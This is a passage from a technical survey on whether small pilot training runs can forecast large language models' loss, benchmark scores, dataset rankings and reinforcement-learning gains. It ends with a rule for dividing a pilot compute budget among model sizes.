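| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average score on all 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

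These improvements are less useful than they look. Heineman and colleagues used the same measure for the pilots and the targets, so the last column shows how well the pilots predict which 1B model will have the lowest loss on the answers. That model may not be the one that answers the most questions correctly. Magnusson's team got a similar result for mathematics, where decision accuracy rose above 80% only when they ranked the 1B models, as well as the pilots, by probability.

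Low noise at the target scale matters as much as low noise in the pilots. For GSM8K, the signal-to-noise ratio at 1 billion parameters was 1.2 with the usual score, so the gap between the best and worst datasets was hardly larger than the variation between checkpoints. No pilot could reliably forecast that ranking, because most of it is noise. A 1B target can't show a developer planning a much larger model which dataset leads to better mathematics once models can solve the problems.

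Two simpler changes helped a little. With pilots of 60 million parameters, averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints of both pilots and targets raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios made decisions 2.6% more accurate than using the full benchmark. The 20 subjects with the worst ratios included half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors.

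### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Magnusson's team set the hyperparameters by model size alone, so every dataset got the same settings at a given size. But different datasets can have different best settings, and in practice a developer will tune the final run to the dataset they choose. When the best settings differ, the error from an unsuitable learning rate doesn't cancel out when datasets are compared, because it is larger for some than for others.

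Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets gives better results. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, and on a version with more of the repeated text removed. The original DCLM did better in loss and on five benchmarks at the lower of two common learning rates, but the other version did better at the slightly higher rate. They ran each comparison with three seeds.

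They explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, one step changes the loss on the test text by approximately:

change in loss ≈ −ηa + η²b/2

Here a measures how well the update suits the test text, and b measures how much the loss curves upwards along the update, which makes large steps overshoot. Suppose dataset P has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and dataset Q has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Q by 0.0089, so P looks better. At 0.1, P lowers it by 0.06 and Q by 0.08, so Q looks better. When the learning rate is small enough, the second term hardly matters and a determines the ranking.

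Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training pilots with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for language models. They tested this on 23 datasets, with targets of up to 1 billion parameters that they tuned separately for each dataset. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between pilots and targets was below 0.75, but with low rates it was above 0.92 for all three types of pilot they tried. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 would mean that pilots put about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order. The 78% is close to the 80% that Magnusson's team found, although the datasets and measures were different.

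If a developer ran pilots with a standard learning rate and took only the top few datasets to full scale, even the best of them could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available dataset would have given.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the method works for random-feature models, simple networks where training adjusts only the last layer. If such a model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. Real language models are much more complicated, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

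A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, so a developer can't use its loss to forecast the target's loss and needs separate pilots for that. The ranking also depends heavily on the test text, because at low rates it mainly reflects how closely each dataset resembles that text. The main tests used text from the Pile, and 10 of the 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile's sources. But low rates also improved the rankings on most of the benchmarks, so the benefit was not limited to matching the Pile.

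### A test with a 7-billion-parameter target

When the teams of Magnusson, Heineman and Wang checked how well pilots rank pretraining datasets, their targets had about 1 billion parameters at most, far fewer than leading models have. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small test with a larger target, though for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. The researchers took seven selections of training examples from a search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores are averages over four benchmarks:

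| Selection | Score at 1.5B | Score at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 44.54 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 39.47 |

The order stayed the same from 1.5B to 7B for 17 of the 21 pairs, or 81%. The best selection at 1.5B came second at 7B by only 0.02 points, so choosing it would have made almost no difference. But selections 6 and 7, which were only 0.16 points apart at 1.5B, differed by about 5 points in the opposite direction at 7B. The researchers conclude that a developer still needs to check the choice on the larger model.

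### Where to place normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tested whether small pilot runs can settle where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each block of a transformer adds its result to its input, and normalization layers rescale the values that pass between blocks to keep them in a steady range. The original transformer of 2017 normalized after each addition (post-norm), which made training delicate. Engineers later tried normalizing at the start of each block instead (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years, and needed a theoretical analysis, to settle on pre-norm.

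The team trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, they tried 128 random configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 configurations at the smallest size and 512 at the middle one, but only 128 at the largest. Assuming compute grows with the square of parameter count, the main runs used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters, mostly on the largest models.

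Pre-norm scaled better across the three sizes the team tested, but the forecast for larger sizes depended on an assumption about the irreducible loss. Post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, whereas a shared one would keep pre-norm ahead by a margin that grew with compute. The team tested each assumption by fitting the two smaller sizes and predicting losses at the third. Both did about equally well, so the pilots gave no reason to prefer either forecast.

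The unknown irreducible loss is a problem here too. If laws P and Q, the invented pair that almost coincide at the pilot sizes, described two designs, a developer would conclude that Q was better because of a difference that noise could have produced.

A shared irreducible loss is a reasonable assumption here, because both designs learn from the same text and should approach the same limit with enough size and training. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly on this basis, but they gave more weight to their direct observations that pre-norm did better at the sizes where the laws were most reliable and was easier to tune throughout. Even if post-norm were better in principle, a developer who couldn't find good settings for it would end up with a worse model.

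The case study is weaker evidence than a forecast because the team already knew which design the field had chosen. The team also tried only 128 configurations at 134 million parameters, so post-norm may have ended up further from its best loss there than at the smaller sizes, which would make it seem to scale worse than it does. The team acknowledges that more tuning would probably improve the post-norm law.

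### Why data is harder to compare than designs

Models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have roughly the same abilities, whatever their size or design. A developer can therefore compare two designs by their losses, and the better design is the one that reaches a given loss with less compute. Lourie and colleagues checked this for pre-norm and post-norm models on several benchmarks and found that both designs followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.

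A lower loss does not reliably indicate a better model when the models were trained on different data. A model trained on simple, repetitive text will have a low training loss because the text is easy to predict, but it may still be poor at science questions. Measuring every model's loss on the same text removes this distortion but can favor datasets that resemble that text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text is poorly correlated with benchmark performance when developers use small models to compare datasets.

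Loss is also harder to extrapolate when comparing datasets, because they generally have different irreducible losses, while two designs trained on the same text can plausibly share one. A model that has learned one dataset perfectly will still make errors in predicting other text, and the size of those errors depends on the dataset. The crossing example gave A and B the same irreducible loss only to keep the arithmetic simple. With real datasets, the developer has to estimate a separate value for each, and in the normalization study, allowing separate values was enough to change the winner.

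Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method only for comparing designs. To compare datasets, a developer must measure abilities more directly, through benchmark scores or the probabilities the model assigns to correct answers. But benchmark scores are often close to chance in the pilots that use the least compute, and ranking datasets by those probabilities can give a different order from the accuracy ranking the developer wants to forecast.

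## Can pilot runs predict what a large model will be able to do?

Developers usually care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, such as answer science questions or write working programs. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, so forecasting an ability normally means forecasting a benchmark score. Pilot runs can quite closely predict the average score over many benchmarks and the scores on some individual ones. On many other individual benchmarks, small models show no trend that a developer could extend.

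### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from the numbers of parameters and tokens, they were off by more than 30 percentage points on average. Their predictions were much more accurate when they split the process into two steps.

The first step fits the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to the task loss, which is the loss on the correct answers. The second converts that loss into a score with an S-shaped curve, fitted to the pilots' task losses and accuracies:

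Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

- L is the task loss, in bits per byte.
- b is the score of a model that guesses, and a + b is the highest score the curve allows.
- L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two.
- k sets how steep the curve is.

For the first step, they used only the final losses of their 16 pilot runs. For the second, they could use about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout training, because finished and unfinished models fell on the same curve. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%, because on some benchmarks the pilots were too weak to show where the curve ends.

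### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

Suppose a four-option test follows this curve, with invented values of b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 1.0 and k = 10. The table shows what happens if the forecast of the task loss is 5% too high, which is close to the average error in Bhagia and colleagues' first step.

| Actual task loss | Actual score | Forecast score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
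| 1.5 | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 points |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 53.3% | 9.2 points |
| 0.6 | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.5 points |

The error barely affects the forecast where the curve is flat, but in the middle it puts the forecast off by 9 points. Benchmarks are most useful for comparing models when scores are in this middle range, so the forecasts developers most want are also the most sensitive to errors in loss.

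The curve itself may also be wrong. If all the pilots have task losses between 1.3 and 1.5, a second curve with L₀ = 0.9 and k = 7.5 matches the first to within half a percentage point at every pilot. At a loss of 0.9, the first curve gives a score of 80% and the second 62.5%. Pilots that score near chance are therefore weak evidence of how well a better model will do, even if the forecast of its loss is perfect.

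Bhagia and colleagues measured the error of each step separately. These are the relative errors for their 7-billion-parameter target:

| Benchmark | Forecast of task loss | Score, given the actual loss | Score, given the forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
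| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |

For ARC-Challenge, the forecast loss was too high and the curve gave too low a score for any given loss, so the two errors added up. For BoolQ, the errors partly cancelled, so the final forecast looks good even though the loss forecast was off by more than 11%. The errors might not cancel for another target model.

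Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their main results because both were noisy. On the other eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B target and 4.2 points for the 13B target. For MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, it was under 2 points for both. The same ladder gave larger errors for a 32B model, which took far more compute to train (the ladder used only 0.45% as much). The noisier benchmarks were again generally harder to predict.

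The forecast also depends on which loss the developer uses as the intermediate step. When the team replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the error on ARC-Challenge at 7B fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, while the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The team could tell which loss worked better on each benchmark only because it already had the target model's scores. It generally recommends the task loss, since web text may have little in common with a new benchmark.

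Bhagia and colleagues suggest that developers can judge beforehand which forecasts to trust by checking how much the task loss varies over the last ten checkpoints of the largest pilot. Across the ten benchmarks, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. But most of the correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had by far the largest variation and error. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33, so the check can identify a very noisy benchmark but is a weak guide to the rest.

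### Averages are easier than single benchmarks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average over 17 benchmarks. They trained 104 models on three datasets and related the share of wrong answers to the loss on web text:

Err(L) = ε − c·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that very weak models approach, and c and γ set how fast errors become rarer as the loss falls. The team fitted this curve and a scaling law for loss to six small models, then chained the two to forecast the scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The six pilots took about a twentieth of that model's compute. The table gives the relative errors in the forecast share of wrong answers:

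| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

An error of 80% is so large that a model that gets 40% of the questions wrong could be forecast to get 72% or 8% wrong. The average across benchmarks is probably easier to predict because different benchmarks jump and flatten at different losses, which smooths the combined curve. A developer can therefore forecast the average well without knowing which abilities the model will have.

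The 0.05% error was also partly luck. The same method was off by 2.94% for RefinedWeb and by 3.6% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama.

Forecasting benchmark scores takes larger pilots than forecasting loss. Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of the 6.9B model to within 0.7% using only the five smallest pilots, which took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. To forecast scores, they added a pilot with 1.4 billion parameters, which accounted for about nine tenths of the new total of 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. When they left this pilot out of the fit, the error of the RedPajama score forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

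The 17 benchmarks came from a set of 46. A benchmark qualified if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This rule ensured that the pilots' scores contained some information, but it also limits the main result to abilities already visible in small models.

### The GPT-4 coding forecast

The best-known advance forecast of an ability is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which also includes a forecast of loss. Engineers used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python functions. They recorded the forecast before training finished and used only information from before it began.

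They did not forecast the ordinary score. For each problem, they estimated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work. They then took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged the logarithms over a group of problems, and fitted a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Taking the logarithm of the success rate makes progress visible long before a model solves a problem reliably. An improvement from 1 success in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000 adds only 0.09 percentage points to the success rate, but it changes the logarithm as much as an improvement from 10% to 100%.

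The method doesn't work for problems a model never solves, because the pass rate is then zero and its logarithm is undefined. The engineers therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. They sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. According to OpenAI, the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. As with the loss forecast, the report gives no numerical errors.

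The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the average pass rate, which is the score a user would see. A model that passes each of two problems 30% of the time has the same average logarithm as one that passes the first problem 90% of the time and the second 10%, because 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1 both equal 0.09. But the first model's average pass rate is 30%, and the second model's is 50%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this difference, because pass rates within a group are more alike.

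### Benchmarks that don't improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues and looked at all 46 benchmarks. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved along a smooth curve like the one that Gadre and colleagues fitted to the average. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- On some, scores got worse as the loss fell (inverse scaling).
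- On some, scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- On some, scores improved but with a lot of scatter.
- On some, scores showed no trend.
- On some, scores stayed low and then rose quickly, so an S-shaped curve fitted better (breakthrough scaling).

The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a new benchmark will be predictable, but it isn't an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. A benchmark in the last group might be predictable with the S-shaped curve that Bhagia and colleagues use, if the pilot runs reach the part of the curve where scores rise. Some benchmarks without a trend may also have been too hard for all the models, the largest of which had only 6.9 billion parameters.

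Whether scores follow a predictable trend also depends on details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten benchmarks that both Gadre's team and Magnusson's team had used. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The teams' versions of the benchmark differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in Magnusson's results, but only because the models' losses were too close together. A trend appeared over the wider range of losses in Gadre's results. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out Social IQa because the software that Gadre's team used had wrong answers marked as correct for it.

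Inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task, is especially risky for forecasters because a clear trend in the pilot runs can reverse at larger scales. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, produced one called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value or by its outcome. Among OpenAI's smaller models, scores fell as model size increased, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend. An engineer extrapolating from the earlier scores would have forecast a further decline. Researchers call this pattern, in which scores fall and then recover, U-shaped scaling.

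### How much of a jump comes from the scoring

Researchers call an ability emergent if models show no sign of it up to some scale and then improve quickly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, and that the models themselves improve gradually.

Take a question whose answer is ten tokens long, and suppose that a model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

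| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A developer who measured only complete answers would see the ability appear suddenly, but could anticipate it by measuring the probability of each token. Answer probabilities help small pilots to rank datasets for the same reason.

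A better measure of performance doesn't remove every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and still saw performance stay flat and then rise. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, conclude from earlier work that choosing the measure carefully reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it. Neither group estimates what share of the known jumps would remain.

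Developers also can't always choose the less strict measure. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the user cares about the strict score. A developer could forecast the probability per token and convert it to a strict score, but the conversion magnifies errors. In the example above, a forecast of 92% per token instead of 90% would raise the predicted score from 34.9% to 43.4%.

The format of the questions can create a jump too. Bhagia and colleagues scored multiple-choice tests by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability when given only the question. In the other common format, the model is given all the options and picks a letter. Models generally can't do this until they have several billion parameters, even if they do well in the first format. The largest model in their ladder had 1.3 billion parameters, and they found scores in the second format harder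 to extrapolate.

### Equal loss, similar abilities

The second step of the forecast assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints. The study varied one factor at a time to see whether the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on benchmark answers changed.

The training data made a large difference. The tokenizer and the architecture usually made little difference, and model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost none. The table compares two quite different designs, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba (a state-space model), each with about 420 million parameters, after roughly 8 billion training tokens.

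| Training data | Design | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on ordinary text, but their losses on benchmark answers differ by 0.74. When the two designs are trained on the same data, their losses on benchmark answers differ by at most 0.16. A developer can therefore fit the second step to models of many sizes and training lengths, but must refit it if the training data change.

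The finding that two models with the same loss perform alike helps a developer predict a larger model's abilities only once somebody has trained a model on the same data to the loss in question. If the final run is meant to reach a loss of 2.0 and the best pilot reached 2.4, the developer has no such model to test. The developer must then extend the curve from loss to ability, and the curve may bend.

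Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers, which can improve without any change in the score. Their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, yet their losses on its correct answers followed the fitted curve as closely as their losses on other benchmarks did. The curve does not show when such a model will start answering the questions correctly.

### Fine-tuning a small model to see what comes next

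Snell and colleagues got a signal from small models that score at chance on a task by fine-tuning them on examples of it. Fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, when they are weaker overall, and with more examples the improvement begins at a higher loss still.

The researchers describe the start of improvement with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss in pretraining, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They model how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, as

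E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data, estimate all the constants together, and then reduce D to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. This gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to improve.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The checkpoints with 3 billion parameters scored near chance on four benchmarks, while those with 7 and 13 billion began to improve before the end of training. Using only the 3B checkpoints, the researchers predicted the starting point to within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. The table compares the compute of the first model that showed the ability with that of the best model the forecast needed:

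| Benchmark | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

This forecasting range is useful but short, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the GPT-4 coding forecast, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute. That forecast covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally, whereas theirs starts from models that show no sign of the ability. On GSM8K, one of their forecasts missed the 0.1 tolerance even though an earlier one with less data had met it, so the results depend partly on luck.

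A tolerance of 0.1 is also large in terms of model size. The researchers applied their method to Llama 2 and APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They predicted that improvement would begin at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would require a model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion. A difference of 0.15 in loss therefore corresponded to a model more than four times as large. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not train a larger Llama 2 on the same data.

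The method predicts when an ability will appear but not how strong it will become, and it needs training examples of the ability. It is unclear why fine-tuning works as an early signal. Fine-tuning may bring out something the model has already learned, or it may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway.

### Forecasting the results of reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A forecast based only on pretraining runs does not account for any capabilities added at this stage.

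Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measure the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they keep out of training, and describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after spending compute C on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
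- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate rises.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's training and extrapolated it to 45,000.

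These forecasts extrapolate from the early part of a run by factors of two to three. The first half of the 8B run, used as a pilot, takes a much larger share of the full run's compute than the pilots for loss forecasts that extrapolate by a factor of 300 or more. The curve also applies to only one model and one set of problems, so fitting it to a small model doesn't give the ceiling of a large one.

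The curve can still save compute when a developer chooses a training method, because the method that leads early may have a lower ceiling. For example, suppose two invented methods both start at a pass rate of 0.20, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 0.36 to 0.34 after 2,000 hours, but the second leads by 0.59 to 0.51 after 100,000. Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real methods. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes that people had credited with raising the ceiling, such as reordering the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached it.

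Like the irreducible loss, the ceiling is hard to estimate from runs that stop far short of it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning ends long before the curve flattens, and compares the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both laws fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Extrapolations to twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning, where training was noisier. The simpler law can't hold indefinitely, because it would predict a pass rate above 100% at high enough compute.

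The forecasts also assume that training stays stable. Some methods that Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve fitted to earlier data would not have predicted the breakdown.

### Dangerous abilities

OpenAI argued in its GPT-4 report that knowing a model's capabilities before training it can improve decisions about safety and deployment. It said it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before future large runs. Snell and colleagues list deception, writing malicious software and helping with biological weapons as abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for.

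Neither paper forecasts an ability like these. The closest are the coding forecasts, which cover self-contained problems with a clear test of success. An agent that breaks into a computer system has to combine many skills over many steps, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may be less informative in such cases. The task also resembles the ten-token answer, because the agent fails if any essential step fails. Its success rate could stay near zero in every pilot while each skill improves, so a developer would learn more from measuring the steps individually than from counting complete successes.

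## How should a pilot budget be divided among runs?

A developer with a compute budget for pilots must decide how many runs to do at each size, which to do first, and when to stop a run that isn't helping. The aim is a small error at the target size, which a close fit to the pilots does not guarantee. Errors at some sizes affect the forecast much more than errors at others, and runs at some sizes use far more compute. Three papers from 2026 each address one of these decisions.

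### How tuning error shrinks with more runs

Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for the number of runs at each size, for developers who tune every size by random search and keep the lowest loss they find. That loss is always somewhat above the best possible one, and the gap shrinks as the search gets longer.

How fast it shrinks depends on the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably raises the loss. A search may cover seven hyperparameters and still have a γ of 1 or 2. For example, if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, those two settings would count as one.

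Near the best configuration, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. Configurations whose loss is within g of the best therefore lie within a distance proportional to √g, and in γ dimensions they fill a share of the search space proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of M random configurations typically falls where this share is about 1/M. Solving for g gives the tuning error:

ε = A·M^(−2/γ)

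Doubling the number of runs halves the error when γ = 2 and cuts it to a quarter when γ = 1. If the losses near the optimum are equally spread out in each case, a developer who needs 100 runs to reach a given error at γ = 2 would need about 14 at γ = 1 and nearly 860 at γ = 3.

Lourie and colleagues estimated γ at each model size from the losses of the best random configurations. γ fell as models grew and reached 1 for the larger ones, which was the lowest value their fitting program allowed. Training longer affected γ much less than increasing model size did.

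### Deriving the number of runs

An error at one size moves the forecast in proportion to that size's leverage, so the total error is at most the sum of the tuning errors, each multiplied by its leverage. The developer wants to minimize

|h₁|A₁M₁^(−2/γ₁) + … + |h_K|A_K M_K^(−2/γ_K)

while spending no more than the pilot budget:

c₁M₁ + … + c_K M_K = C

- M_j is the number of random configurations tried at size j.
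- γ_j is the effective number of hyperparameters at that size.
- h_j is the leverage of size j for the chosen target.
- c_j is the compute that one run at size j takes, and C is the whole pilot budget.
- A_j sets the scale of the tuning error. It equals the spread of losses near the best configuration, as a share of the reducible loss, times a factor that is 1 when γ_j = 2 and 2 when γ_j = 1.

At the best division, one more unit of compute lowers the error by the same amount at every size. Otherwise the developer could improve the forecast by moving compute from one size to another. Calling this common amount λ and differentiating gives

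(2/γ_j)·|h_j|A_j M_j^(−2/γ_j − 1) / c_j = λ

and solving for the number of runs gives the rule:

M_j = (2|h_j|A_j / (γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

The developer then adjusts λ until the runs' total compute equals the budget. The exponent is 1/2 when γ = 2 and 1/3 when γ = 1. If each run needs four times as much compute, the developer should do half as many runs when γ = 2 and 63% as many when γ = 1. The total compute used at a given model size rises with the compute per run, but less than proportionally.

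### An example with four sizes

Lourie and colleagues apply the rule to the ladder from the earlier leverage example, whose four sizes have leverages of −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1 for a target one step beyond the largest. A run takes 1, 4, 16 or 64 units of compute, depending on the model's size, as it would if each model had twice the parameters and twice the tokens of the one before. They assume γ is 2 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the two larger ones.

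Suppose also that the spread of losses is the same at every size, and use it as the unit of error. With λ = 1/8,000, the formula for the largest size gives the cube root of 2 × 1 × 2 × 8,000/64 = 500, or about 8 runs. For the smallest it gives the square root of 4,000, or about 63. The whole plan costs about 740 units:

| Size | Cost of one run | γ | Leverage | Runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
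| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1/2 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 1/2 | 10 | 160 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 512 |

The largest size gets 8 of the 82 runs but 69% of the compute. The second size has no leverage, so the rule gives it no runs, but Lourie and colleagues keep one run there to anchor the fit. The allocation depends little on the assumption about spread. If A_j is equal at all sizes instead, the smallest size gets about 85 runs and the others hardly change.

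Two simpler plans with similar budgets show how much the division matters. The last column gives the largest error that tuning should cause in the forecast on average, as a share of the spread, using exact formulas for small numbers of runs:

| Plan | Runs, smallest size to largest | Total compute | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie's rule | 63, 1, 10, 8 | 739 | 3.8% |
| Same number of runs at each size | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 765 | 7.7% |
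| Same compute at each size | 184, 46, 11, 3 | 736 | 10.9% |

Giving every model size the same number of runs leaves the smallest models poorly tuned, although more runs there would take almost no compute. Splitting the compute equally instead leaves only three runs at the size with the highest leverage. The bound is conservative because it adds up the errors as if they all pushed the forecast in the same direction. Poor tuning always raises the measured loss, so errors at the smallest size, which has negative leverage, partly cancel errors at the larger sizes. A developer could exploit this cancellation only by knowing the size of each error in advance.

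### How far to trust the rule

Lourie and colleagues derived the rule after their main experiments and left testing it to future work. Their own search was close to the equal-runs plan.

Real searches take much more compute than the example because the rule's formula for tuning error applies only to configurations close enough to the best one for the loss to rise with the square of the distance. Lourie and colleagues estimate that, at the end of training, about 8% of their random configurations were in this region at 4 million parameters, 12% at 34 million and 50% at 134 million. To get 63, 1, 10 and 8 useful runs at their four smallest sizes, a developer with the same search ranges would have to launch about 790, 13, 125 and 67, which would take nearly ten times as much compute. The need for these extra runs also fits their finding that 64 configurations per size gave a poor forecast and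 256 a good one. A developer who already knows roughly which settings work can search narrower ranges and waste fewer runs.

The calculation also ignores random variation between runs with identical settings. Once the remaining tuning error is smaller than this variation, a longer search mostly finds lucky runs, and the lowest loss it finds can be below the average loss of the best settings.

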